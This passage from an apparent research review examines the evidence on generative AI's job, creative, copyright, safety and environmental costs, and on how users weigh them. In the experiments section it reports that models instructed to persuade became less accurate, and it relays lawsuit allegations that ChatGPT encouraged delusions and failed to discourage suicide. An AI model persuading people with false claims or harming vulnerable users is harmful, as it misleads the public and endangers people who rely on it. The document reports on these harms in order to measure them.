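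A better test would compare firms that faced the same interest rates and hired at the same pace during the pandemic, but only some of which then adopted AI. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum came closer with data on 285,000 firms. At firms that had advertised for staff to integrate AI, junior hiring slowed sharply from early 2023 while senior employment kept growing, according to AI World. But firms that already planned to manage with fewer juniors may have been more likely to adopt AI. The ideal test would compare firms that got AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, for example because a supplier introduced it region by region.

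### France and Canada

The French results resemble the American ones. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues studied hiring on permanent contracts in *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026. Between November 2022 and March 2026, such hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. That meant about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations, which include translators and journalists.

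The 28% covers new hires, so it isn't comparable with the American 19%, which covers everyone in work. Young people in exposed French jobs also left them less often. The number of permanent contracts that ended fell by 23%, compared with 6% in the least exposed jobs. When fewer people join and fewer leave, the number employed may hardly change. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. The harm so far falls mainly on people looking for a first job, and it can be hidden in figures for total employment.

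Statistics Canada has found less sign of an AI effect on jobs. Mehdi and Frenette, in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* identifies a large decline in coding-intensive jobs as an exception. MoneySense reported on a later Statistics Canada study under the headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics (2026).

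The Canadian findings don't rule out harm to particular groups. The Bank of Canada reports that unemployed people from occupations highly exposed to AI increasingly struggle to find work, although workers in those occupations are no more likely than others to lose their jobs. The difficulty in the United States and France is also in getting hired.

### Demand for creative work

Creative workers may lose paid work to AI, and developers may use their creations without permission. Either harm can occur without the other. An illustrator can lose a commission to a model trained only on licensed pictures, and a developer can copy a novel without reducing the book's sales.

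Many creative workers are self-employed, so payroll records miss them, but freelance platforms record each job and payment. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compared freelancers who offered writing services on the platform Upwork with freelancers in less affected fields, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The writers got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Freelancers who worked with images had similar losses after the release of image generators, and a good record on the platform did not protect freelancers.

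*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) counted job advertisements on a large freelance platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to work that AI was less able to do, such as video and audio services. After image generators appeared, advertisements for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17%. These falls are larger than those on Upwork at least partly because the two studies count different things. Advertisements may fall because new clients don't arrive, while established freelancers keep some of their regular ones. Both studies end in 2023, when the models were much weaker than they are now, and neither can track clients who took their work elsewhere.

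Translators faced automation before chatbots existed. *Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared local labour markets across the United States from 2010 to 2023. Where the use of Google Translate rose by an extra percentage point, employment of translators grew about 0.7 percentage points less. Some of the recent decline in translation work may therefore continue an older trend.

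There is less observed data on creators' incomes. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British union, 37% of illustrators and 43% of translators said that generative AI had reduced the value of their income. Those who had lost work had more reason to answer, and creators can't easily tell whether they lost a client to AI or for another reason. Like the game industry's hostile view of generative AI, the survey results show how creators see their situation. Tax records or invoices from before and after 2022 would measure their losses better.

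National employment figures are also ambiguous. Mehdi, Lesica and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of slower employment growth in certain Canadian cultural industries since late 2022, but couldn't separate the effect of AI from earlier trends and other economic pressures. They also found that jobs in these industries have greater potential to benefit from AI as an aid.

Publishers may lose income when an AI answer saves readers a visit to the website it draws on. Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. The summaries probably didn't cause the whole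 difference, since Google shows them more often for questions that a short answer can settle.

### Copyright rulings and settlements

Copyright cases deal mainly with unlicensed use, but American courts also consider whether the original work is being replaced. The "fair use" rule allows copying without permission in some circumstances, and one factor is whether the copying harms the market for the original. The first major rulings on generative AI came in 2025.

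| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Authors v. Anthropic (US, June 2025) | Training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies wasn't |
| Authors v. Meta (US, June 2025) | Meta won because the authors offered too little evidence of harm to their market |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI (UK, November 2025) | Getty lost its main remaining copyright claim, having dropped its claim about training |
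| GEMA v. OpenAI (Germany, November 2025) | OpenAI infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics |

In the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria thought that AI developers would often need permission to train on copyrighted material, because a model can flood the market with competing works. But the authors who sued hadn't shown that this had happened to their books. Studies of sales and freelance demand could therefore affect future cases.

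Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, to settle the claims over pirated copies. A judge gave preliminary approval that September. American law lets courts award at least $750 for each infringed work, even if the owner can't prove any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. The two sides settled on a sum within that range to avoid a trial, so the payment isn't an estimate of what the authors lost.

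### What incident databases count

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI. The best known is the AI Incident Database, whose editors record events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit a case, and most entries are based on news reports. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

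That increase doesn't show that AI became more dangerous to use, because the number of occasions on which harm could have happened may also have grown. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 100 million in November 2023 to about 300 million in December 2024. If every incident had involved ChatGPT, the number of incidents per weekly user would have fallen by almost half (1.56 ÷ 3 = 0.52). But the database covers all kinds of AI, including driverless cars and facial recognition, so no single measure of use fits all the incidents.

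Calculating a rate from incident counts requires a different denominator for each harm. For dangerous medical advice, it would be the number of medical questions people asked, and for emotional dependence, the number of regular users. Companies hold most of these figures. The incident counts also have gaps, because journalists rarely hear about private harms and may report more cases when the subject is in the news. Incident databases are more useful for discovering new kinds of failure than for measuring how often they occur.

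In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. The figure shows how many users may need help, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT made them better or worse, because people who never use chatbots also have suicidal thoughts.

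### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, after Florida did in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

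These are allegations until a court rules on them or OpenAI admits them. A lawsuit can produce evidence that researchers can't get, such as full chat records and internal safety tests. A court could find that OpenAI misled the public, or that ChatGPT contributed to one person's death, but neither finding would show how often such harm occurs. Lawyers choose serious cases with good records, and the complaints leave out people who had similar conversations and came to no harm, or who got help because of them.

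### Experiments on false information and emotional reliance

Researchers can measure an effect on users directly by assigning people at random to different conversations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this with nearly 77,000 British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers compared their views with those of people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation. They also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

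The models changed people's views most when the researchers told them to fill their arguments with facts and evidence, but the same instruction made the models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. This is strong evidence that a chatbot can persuade people while giving them false information. However, the researchers paid the participants to have these conversations and told the models to persuade them. The harm to the public also depends on how often people discuss politics with chatbots and whether anyone has set those chatbots up to persuade.

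*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment on emotional reliance with 981 people. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Participants were supposed to use it for at least five minutes a day.

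People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end of the experiment, depended on it more and socialised less with other people. This finding has attracted the most attention, but it doesn't show that heavy use caused these problems, because participants chose how long to talk and lonely people may have talked for longer. The effects of the assigned conditions are better evidence, and they were smaller and mixed. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is worse than not using one.

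### Why these harms have no common total

Measuring a social harm from AI requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, whereas a meter can record energy use directly. Nobody can observe the job a graduate would have been offered without AI, or how lonely a user would have been without a chatbot, and each study estimates these outcomes from a different comparison group.

The categories also overlap. A translator who can't find work may appear in the employment figures, the freelance data and a copyright settlement, so adding the three would count part of the same loss more than once. Even without double counting, a total would depend on a value judgement about how much each harm matters.

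## Do people judge the size of the costs correctly?

The best-known figures for what a short chatbot answer uses are about ten times too high for energy and probably dozens of times too high for water. It is less clear how many people believe them, because researchers have rarely tested what the public knows, and some of the tests rely on disputed figures. People may also underestimate other effects, such as the energy used to generate video and run coding agents.

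### From "10 times more" to 3 watt-hours

Luccioni and colleagues trace the claim that a ChatGPT request uses 3 Wh, ten times as much as a Google search, to a remark that didn't mention energy. In 2023, John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with an LLM would "likely cost 10 times more than a standard keyword search". Google had put the energy for an average search at 0.3 Wh in a 2009 blog post. In October 2023, the researcher Alex de Vries multiplied that figure by ten to get 3 Wh.

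Both numbers were weak evidence. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI or Microsoft, which ran ChatGPT's computers, so his knowledge of ChatGPT was second-hand. Google had rebuilt its search engine since 2009, and search now uses the same type of model as chatbots.

According to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), De Vries also drew on an early 2023 estimate by SemiAnalysis. That estimate assumed 4,000 tokens of input and a 2,000-token answer (about 1,500 words), much longer than a typical reply. Assuming a 500-token answer, newer chips and a somewhat smaller model, Epoch AI calculated about 0.3 Wh per query.

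The old figure of 3 Wh per request may have been reasonable when de Vries published it, since Google's median prompt apparently still used about 8 Wh in May 2024. The problem is largely that people kept quoting 3 Wh after chatbots had become more efficient. Even at 3 Wh, 20 requests a day would use only about 0.2% of an average American household's electricity.

Luccioni and colleagues searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption" and classified 100 articles published by 11 April 2025 to see how far the 3 Wh figure had spread. Of these, 53 included the figure or the comparison with a Google search. Another 22 included a different precise number, probably often derived from the same 3 Wh. The researchers describe all 75 as giving estimates without mentioning uncertainty or even citing a source. Of the rest, 11 gave global figures for data centres, 8 dealt with other topics, and only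 5 included calls for caution or more transparency. The counts don't measure how many people read the articles or believed them.

Old figures also persist in academic writing. The review article *Climate Change, Health and Informatics* repeats the "five cars" estimate and states that a generative AI search uses up to 30 times as much energy as a standard one.

Corrections can contain mistakes too. Transformer's *We're getting the argument about AI's environmental impact all wrong* describes a 2019 claim about the emissions from watching Netflix, which the IEA found to be about 90 times too high. The article also reports an 88-fold error in the 2019 estimate for Google's BERT model, but that error was in the much larger figure for an automated search of model designs.

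### How half a litre came to describe one answer

The half-litre of water comes from Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Making AI Less 'Thirsty'*, who estimated that GPT-3 consumes 500 mL for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length answers. They used this formula:

water = server energy × (cooling water per kWh + PUE × power-station water per kWh)

"Making AI Less 'Thirsty'" assumes that each request uses 4 Wh, based on OpenAI's estimate for GPT-3. At Microsoft's average American data centre, a request would then use about 17 mL of water (0.004 kWh × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.142) = 0.0169 litres). Only 2.2 mL of that evaporates at the data centre, and the rest is used to generate the electricity. Half a litre would cover about 30 requests, but only about 10 in Washington State, where hydropower reservoirs lose a lot of water to evaporation.

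Some later writers attribute the whole half-litre to one answer. For example, Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, cite Li and colleagues for the claim that a medium-length GPT-3 response "requires half a liter of water". Half a litre is about 30 times the American average in that study. The slip is in the introduction to their paper for CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and their experiment on energy labels doesn't depend on it.

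But not everyone who says "a bottle per request" has misread the original study. In September 2024, the Washington Post published an estimate by Shaolei Ren, one of the GPT-3 study's researchers, that GPT-4 uses 519 mL of water to write a 100-word email. The estimate assumed that writing the email took 140 Wh, 35 times the earlier figure. Other outlets soon repeated it, including Fortune in *How much water does AI use?*.

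The estimate of 140 Wh per email fails two simple checks. *I might have found the specific way the "AI uses a bottle* (Masley) calculates that one email would have occupied a whole server for 50 seconds, since the kind that ran GPT-4 draws about 10 kW. In practice, such a server handles many requests at once. *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use* (hauntsaninja, 2025) compares the estimate with OpenAI's prices. At $10 per million tokens, a 120-token email cost the customer about 0.12 cents, while 140 Wh of electricity at 10 cents per kWh would cost 1.4 cents. hauntsaninja works for OpenAI and used the price of a newer model, GPT-4o, but the gap is large enough to cast serious doubt on the estimate.

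Masley, a long-standing critic of the bottle claim, guesses that Ren scaled up figures for a small model as if GPT-4 used all its parameters for every token. Ren says in Sentient's *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use* that the energy figure came from the mid-2024 version of the EcoLogits calculator. Ren calls it the best estimate possible at the time, but says that it "should not be used to describe general AI/ChatGPT or today's optimized systems". EcoLogits now estimates about 6 mL of water for an email, 85 times less than the 2024 figure.

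### Direct tests of what people know

Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Action*, surveyed 77 people in March and April 2025, mostly academics, software developers and students. They found their respondents through mailing lists, LinkedIn and targeted emails. Of these, 94.8% said they were at least somewhat aware of how much energy LLMs use, but the researchers concluded that 88.3% misestimated it. One question asked how a ChatGPT request compares with a Google search:

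| ChatGPT's energy use compared with a Google search | People |
|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 25 |
| 5 times as much | 37 |
| Twice as much | 6 |
| The same | 2 |
| Less | 2 |
| Don't know | 5 |

The 88.3% is 68 people, the same number who answered two, five or ten times. Patkar and colleagues don't explain their scoring, but they seem to have counted all of these answers as wrong. Yet they put a ChatGPT prompt at 0.30 to 0.40 Wh and a search at about 0.04 Wh, which means a prompt uses 7.5 to 10 times as much energy. By those figures, the 25 people who chose "10 times" were about right.

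The correct answer depends on how much energy a search uses. If it uses 0.3 Wh, Google's figure from 2009, a ChatGPT request uses about the same amount, and only the two people who said so were right. It's unclear whether either figure applies to searches today, because Google now often adds an AI summary to the results.

A second question asked how many prompts use as much energy as fully charging an iPhone 14. The researchers put the answer at 30 to 40, but the options people chose were 20, 50, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so none was exactly right. Just under half chose 20 or 50, the nearest options. The other 41 people chose 100 or more, which means they underestimated the energy of a prompt, overestimated the phone's battery, or both. This small survey therefore doesn't show that people generally exaggerate how much energy a chatbot uses. Patkar and colleagues also say they designed these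 questions to explore people's perceptions rather than test their accuracy.

A larger British survey has a similar problem. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body, commissioned an online poll of 2,000 people in November 2024. *Simplistic searches on Large Language Models bad for the environment* (IET, 2024) reports that only 16% were aware of the environmental impacts of LLMs, and nearly a third thought that writing a 100-word email with an LLM took no water. The IET contrasted these answers with the Washington Post's estimate of half a litre. If the true figure is about 6 mL or less, "none" was much closer to it than half a litre.

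The most promising American evidence is a nationally representative survey of 3,043 people, presented at the National Academies in August 2025. *Reducing the Costs and Environmental Impacts of AI* (Miller, 2025), the slides from that presentation, reports that 88% had used generative AI in the past month and describes a "widespread lack of knowledge" about its energy use and environmental impact. No full paper seems to have followed, and without the questions and scoring it is hard to tell whether people gave wrong answers or only felt uninformed.

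### Concern compared with emissions

In 2025, Americans were more worried about AI's environmental impact than about the impact of meat or air travel, which emit far more greenhouse gas. The first column of figures below comes from the September 2025 AP-NORC poll, which also found that 29% were highly concerned about cryptocurrency.

| Industry | Extremely or very concerned | Approximate share of world emissions |
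|---|---|---|
| AI | 41% | 0.1% to 0.2% of carbon dioxide |
| Meat production | 29% | 12% to 15% of all greenhouse gases (all livestock) |
| Air travel | 23% | 2.5% of carbon dioxide |

The AI share is based on *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025), which estimates that AI systems could emit between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. The livestock and aviation shares are rounded from widely used estimates by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the IEA. The livestock figure includes meat, milk and eggs. The AI and aviation figures count only carbon dioxide, so they leave out other ways these industries can warm the climate. These differences are too small to change the order. Aviation emits at least ten times as much carbon dioxide as AI.

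The same is true of water. Producing a kilogram of beef takes about 925 litres, not counting rain, according to Sentient, which encourages its readers to eat less meat. That is as much water as about 150,000 chatbot emails use at 6 mL each, or more than 30,000 at 29 mL, one of the higher recent estimates.

Some of the mismatch may come from how people see meat and flying, rather than how they see AI. *Does Committing to Green Goals Always Lead to Impactful Action?* reviews research suggesting that people underestimate the impact of diet and transport and overestimate the benefits of small actions such as recycling. People also hear about AI's footprint as news, whereas meat and flights are familiar.

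But AP-NORC asked about environmental impact in general, not current emissions, so someone who worries more about AI than about flying isn't necessarily mistaken. They may be thinking about AI's growth. McDermott and Sanders, who covered the poll for the Associated Press, link the results to anxiety about AI's growing energy demands, and AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

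However, growth alone is unlikely to put AI's emissions above aviation's by 2030. Transformer cites forecasts by Epoch AI in which data centres use up to about 1,900 TWh of electricity in 2030, twice what the IEA expects. At today's emissions of about 360 g per kWh, all data centres together would then emit roughly 680 million tonnes, compared with about 950 million for aviation now. Someone thinking about 2040, or expecting AI to develop much faster, could reasonably disagree.

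Local effects are a better reason to rank AI highly, because a global share of emissions is a poor measure of the effects on a neighbourhood's air, water or electricity bills. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports that 65% of respondents in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll opposed an AI data centre in their community. Opponents mainly cited electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%). Higher bills aren't an environmental impact, but people may not separate the two when they answer a general question.

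People may also be judging usefulness. Someone who sees flights as necessary and chatbots as toys may object more to chatbots, even though their footprint is smaller. Emissions figures can't show that this value judgement is wrong.

### Where people may underestimate

Someone who applied the 3 Wh estimate to every use would overestimate the energy needed for a short answer by a factor of about ten, but underestimate it by a factor of about 40 for a typical short video and 50 for a task given to a coding agent. This is an inference from the figures in circulation, since none of the surveys above asked about video or agents.

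Users get little help in telling these uses apart. Luccioni and colleagues found that in May 2025, 84% of the tokens that passed through OpenRouter came from models whose developers had disclosed nothing about their environmental impact. A chat box also looks the same whether the question is trivial or hard. In *The Electricity Cost of Everyday AI*, Zhang and Long (2026) examined 10,000 chatbot conversations and judged that 6.4% of requests needed no language model and another 35.4% needed only a small one. That doesn't prove that users misjudged the energy, because many chatbots choose the model for them.

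Correcting the figure for a short answer can also make people underestimate the total. Someone who learns that a text prompt uses 0.3 Wh may conclude that AI uses a trivial amount of electricity, although ChatGPT's text prompts account for only a tiny part of AI's use. Comparing AI with other sources of electricity demand is more useful. Data scientist Hannah Ritchie's analysis of an IEA report, cited by Transformer, puts the growth in AI's electricity demand by 2030 at 223 TWh, compared with 697 TWh for air conditioning. The IEA's newer projections imply growth of about 315 TWh at AI-focused data centres between 2025 and 2030, so AI is a substantial source of new demand but far from the largest.

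Exaggerated benefits can also make the net cost look smaller. According to Luccioni and colleagues, the claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% comes from a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group. The consultants based the figure on their experience with clients and didn't publish a detailed calculation.

### Questions with no accepted answer

Nobody can mark an answer about water as right or wrong without first deciding what to count. These are some of the figures in circulation for a single request:

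| Source | Water per request | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.26 mL | Median Gemini text prompt in 2025, cooling only |
| EcoLogits (Sentient) | 6 mL | An email written by ChatGPT in 2026 |
| Li and colleagues | 17 mL | GPT-3 answer at an average US site, cooling and power stations |
| UN University | 29 mL | A text prompt |
| Washington Post | 519 mL | 100-word GPT-4 email, 2024 estimate |

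The 29 mL figure comes from the Free Press Journal's *AI Could Use Water Equal To 1.3 Billion People By 2030*. At the UN University's average of 10 litres of water per kWh, it implies 2.9 Wh per prompt, about seven times what the university's researchers assume for ChatGPT elsewhere. This 2026 water figure may therefore still be based partly on the old 3 Wh estimate.

Comparisons with everyday things depend on the same uncertain estimates of water use per query. Kanchwala reports in *Sam Altman Defends ChatGPT's Water Use* that Altman has said about 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one California almond, though he admitted that the number may not be exact. That many queries would use about 10 litres at 0.26 mL each, or about 230 litres at 6 mL each.

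People's beliefs about social costs are even harder to check, because researchers have no agreed count of data workers or of jobs lost to AI.

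## How do users weigh the costs against the benefits?

People interviewed at length rarely accept or reject generative AI as a whole. They ask what a particular use is for, who controls the system and whose work went into it, and they usually treat the environmental impact as one consideration among several. Many who criticise the industry still use its products. People who disagree about whether users should feel responsible largely accept that one person's text chats use very little energy, but they disagree about whether one person's use is the right thing to judge.

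### Awareness that stops short of one's own use

Many Australians know that generative AI affects the environment, but few have considered how their own use contributes, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Australians aware of AI's environmental costs* (2026). Researchers at the University of New South Wales held online focus groups with adults from cities and regional areas, using discussion, pictures and creative exercises about the future. The fieldwork took place in mid-2025, according to Bailey-Charteris's *Public Understandings of AI*.

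Participants used AI for work and leisure and had heard about its electricity and water use from the news or social media, but they saw the effects as distant. One had always thought of AI "as a tiny thing in your phone". The centre's summary doesn't give the number of participants, and focus groups can't measure how common a view is nationally, so "many" and "few" describe only these discussions.

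Participants' views shifted quickly when the researchers showed them images of server farms and e-waste dumps. Several said they had reconsidered using AI for "trivial" tasks, but what people say just after seeing such images is weak evidence of what they will do later.

The comparisons people remembered were also badly wrong, such as the claims that one prompt is enough to kill a tree and that generating a sentence is like pouring away five litres of water. The EcoLogits calculator estimates that an email uses 6 mL, so five litres would be enough for more than 800 emails. The centre concludes that communication about AI's impact should be more vivid and relatable, but its finding suggests that people remember vivid claims whether or not they are true.

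Some users also doubt that they have a choice. *'You can't put the cat back in the bag once it's out'* (Lupton and Bailey-Charteris, 2026) reports that Australians studied in mid-2025 saw generative AI as mundane software and felt powerless to avoid it when technology companies, and sometimes employers and universities, were so determined to promote it. People who feel that way have little reason to weigh the costs of each use.

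### What makes one use acceptable and another not

*Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how people judge particular uses of generative AI. Between June and August 2026, the Princeton team interviewed 20 people who use Mastodon or Bluesky, two social networks that divide control among many operators and users. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered seven possible uses, such as correcting a post's grammar, generating a picture to go with it or summarising a feed.

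Three participants judged the picture differently. One avoided generating images because of the effect on artists, whose work developers use for training. Another wondered whether the post needed a picture, but thought that anyone who generated one should say so. A third was concerned about energy, and wanted the image to serve a real purpose and carry a clear label. This participant worried less about energy when AI wrote a post, because they believed that images use more than text, which the measured figures support.

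Some participants' views of generative AI depended on what it was used for and who controlled it. One of the harshest critics associated it with problems of labour, copyright and environmental justice, but still saw value in using it for translation. Several participants distrusted systems that large companies control, and one imagined a cooperative whose members would pool their computers to run AI. Another was "not immune to the environmental concerns" but cared more about whether they could trust such companies with their information.

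Talking through examples changed some people's views. One participant started from "AI bad!" but came to see some uses as helpful, and another found they were "not as anti-AI as I might have thought". A survey with only a for-or-against question would not capture these changes. However, people often choose these networks because they dislike central control, so they probably care more about ownership than most users do. The seven examples also differed mainly in what the AI was doing, and Mahinpei and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn attention to purpose.

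### Critics who keep using the product

In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 adults who used generative AI for emotional support at least once a week. Most were young and lived in British cities. The participants wrote 92 diary entries over two weeks, each soon after a conversation with an AI system, and then gave interviews of 25 to 75 minutes.

Eight of the 24 participants believed that developing generative AI may harm the environment and wider society. They thought companies cared mainly about profit, escaped responsibility or were racing to build the best AI. In a diary entry about their own conversation, one participant called the industry's concentration of wealth "a root cause of unsustainability".

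All eight were regular users. The benefits they got were personal and immediate. All 24 participants valued the convenience, and 22 described feeling better during or after a conversation. The harm they described was spread across society, and if they had stopped, they would have lost the support without noticeably reducing the harm. But the study can't show how often such objections make people stop, because anyone who had already stopped wasn't eligible.

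### Refusal, rationing, guilt and blame

Some people, including a minority in several professions, refuse to use generative AI on principle. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) covers 361 students at a US university, of whom 47 (13%) described refusing for ethical reasons. These students follow a fixed rule and don't reconsider it for each task, so a more useful chatbot wouldn't necessarily change their minds. Other students follow their instructor's policy, which 11 of 14 interviewees said was the main influence on whether they used AI in a course.

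In the same study, 45 students (12.5%) mentioned the environment without being prompted. So did 11.6% of participants in the survey by Li and colleagues, although none of its scenarios dealt with energy or water. Neither sample is representative, but these shares are far below the 53% of Americans who say they are highly concerned when a pollster asks directly. Many people seem to worry about the environment but don't think of it first.

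Some users ration AI, using it only when the task seems worth it. One scientist in a study by O'Brien and colleagues would use AI tools only if "desperate", because of their environmental impact. In *Where Does AI Leave a Footprint?* (2026), children who learned about AI's use of resources also set limits for themselves. They debated which questions justified using AI, comparing how much information an answer gave them with the resources it took.

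Some people keep using generative AI but feel guilty about it. *GPTFootprint* (2025) describes a small trial of a browser extension that shows ChatGPT users the environmental footprint of their use. At least five participants reported shock, sadness or guilt. One felt "a little guilty for turning to ChatGPT" instead of doing the research themselves. Hannah Ritchie, a data scientist quoted in Willison's *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?* (2025), thinks that many climate-conscious people feel guilty about using ChatGPT and judge others who do. She stopped worrying after looking at the figures.

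Most participants in the survey by Li and colleagues gave AI companies, regulators and governments some responsibility for dealing with harm, and many gave some to users as well. Fewer people want limits on their own use. Only three of the 77 people surveyed by Patkar and colleagues were unconcerned about technology's environmental impact, but just 23 supported energy-based limits on using AI, while 25 opposed them and 29 were unsure.

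### How much one person's messages add

Ostrovsky puts an average American household's electricity use at about 29,000 Wh a day, and 1% of that is 290 Wh. At 0.6 Wh for a short message to a free chatbot, that would cover:

290 Wh ÷ 0.6 Wh per message ≈ 480 messages a day

That figure is for a whole household. If 2.5 people live there, about 190 messages would use 1% of one person's share of the electricity. But household electricity excludes most driving, flights and the production of food and goods, so the messages would be a smaller part of the person's total footprint. Andy Masley estimated in a July 2026 interview that it takes 200 to 1,000 prompts to raise someone's emissions and water use by 1% (Bateman and Masley, 2026, *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?*).

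Heavier uses consume much more electricity. Two tasks given to a coding agent, at 150 Wh each, add more than 1% to the household's electricity use for the day. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated that his own coding agent used 170 kWh over eight weeks, which is roughly 3,000 Wh a day, or 10% of an average household's use.

Masley also makes an exception for video. Masley's *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment* examines the magazine's example of someone who asks 15 questions, generates ten images and makes three five-second videos, using 2.9 kWh in all. The videos account for 98% of that energy, assuming 944 Wh per video, the top of the published range. At the more typical estimate of 124 Wh, the total would be far lower, but the videos would still account for more than 90%.

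### The dispute over personal responsibility

Masley, a writer and independent researcher, argues that people shouldn't worry about the climate impact of their own chatbot use. Many reply that small savings add up if everyone makes them. In *For the climate, little things don't add up*, Masley answers with the example of everyone stopping their microwave one second early. The total energy saved would sound impressive, but it would be as tiny a share of the world's energy use as each person's saving is of their own. Masley would rather people work on changing the energy system, and thinks AI companies should face far more regulation than they do now.

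Another argument is that chatting takes up time. Masley calculates in *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad* that reading 1,000 answers of 100 words each would take six and a half hours, during which the reader wouldn't be driving or doing something else that uses more energy. This argument holds for someone who reads every answer, but a coding agent can run while its user is driving.

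The climate writer Ketan Joshi replied in August 2025, in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, that figures for single requests are misleading because they leave out the growing number of requests, and the published ones cover text rather than video. Joshi also argued that focusing on single requests presents AI use as the user's decision, when companies build AI into search engines and other products and sometimes make it hard to turn off. Joshi compared this focus to the way fossil fuel companies promoted the "carbon footprint" to shift responsibility onto individuals.

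Joshi and Masley agree on more than their tone suggests. Joshi boycotts generative AI but accepts that a boycott meant to save grams of carbon dioxide won't achieve much. In *Mapping the AI and environment debate*, Masley separates the energy per prompt from the number of prompts and claims to be certain only about the effect of one person's chatbot use. Masley expects AI to benefit the climate overall but says that reasonable people can "radically disagree" about this. Joshi considers the industry harmful and points to new gas power stations that companies are building for data centres.

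People disagree partly because they choose different comparisons. Joshi says that doing a sum with a chatbot takes several million times as much energy as using a calculator. Masley's response to such comparisons is that a digital clock uses a million times as much power as an analogue watch, and nobody thinks it matters. The ratio shows whether a simpler tool would do the job, but judging whether switching would help the climate requires knowing the absolute amount of energy.

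People disagree more deeply about whether to judge a single use, a habit or the industry it supports. Masley is right that the impact of a single use is trivial, at least for text. The impact of a habit can be trivial or substantial, since a habit might be 20 short questions or a day of agent tasks. Judging the industry means also considering its growth, the rebound effect and companies' decisions about defaults. Joshi offers no measurement but suspects that AI generates much of its text, perhaps most, without anyone deliberately asking for it. If so, even very careful users could prevent only part of the demand.

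Joshi's boycott is also a judgement about the industry. Joshi thinks many people avoid generative AI because they don't want to boost the user numbers of companies they consider unethical. ChatGPT has roughly a billion weekly users, so one person leaving has little effect on its numbers or the climate unless others follow. But a person can refuse to take part in something they think is wrong without expecting to stop it. Chellappah argues in *Collective Action and Climate Change* that people can't escape responsibility just because their individual effects are small. Someone who judges actions only by their results could accept the same figures and disagree.

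Each side also accuses the other of distracting people from collective action, but research on other climate behaviour gives little support to either claim. A study that followed nearly 2,800 people for four years found that small green habits neither discouraged collective action nor led to it, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?* (2026). But according to Stanford's *Why common climate messaging often backfires*, messages solely about personal behaviour made people less willing to commit to voting or demonstrating. Telling people to give up chatbots, or telling them only that their own use is harmless, could have the same effect.

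Both sides could support better disclosure by companies. In *Is ChatGPT bad for the environment?*, Gilbert (2025) calls for more openness from AI companies about the climate impact of developing their models, rather than a focus on individual use.

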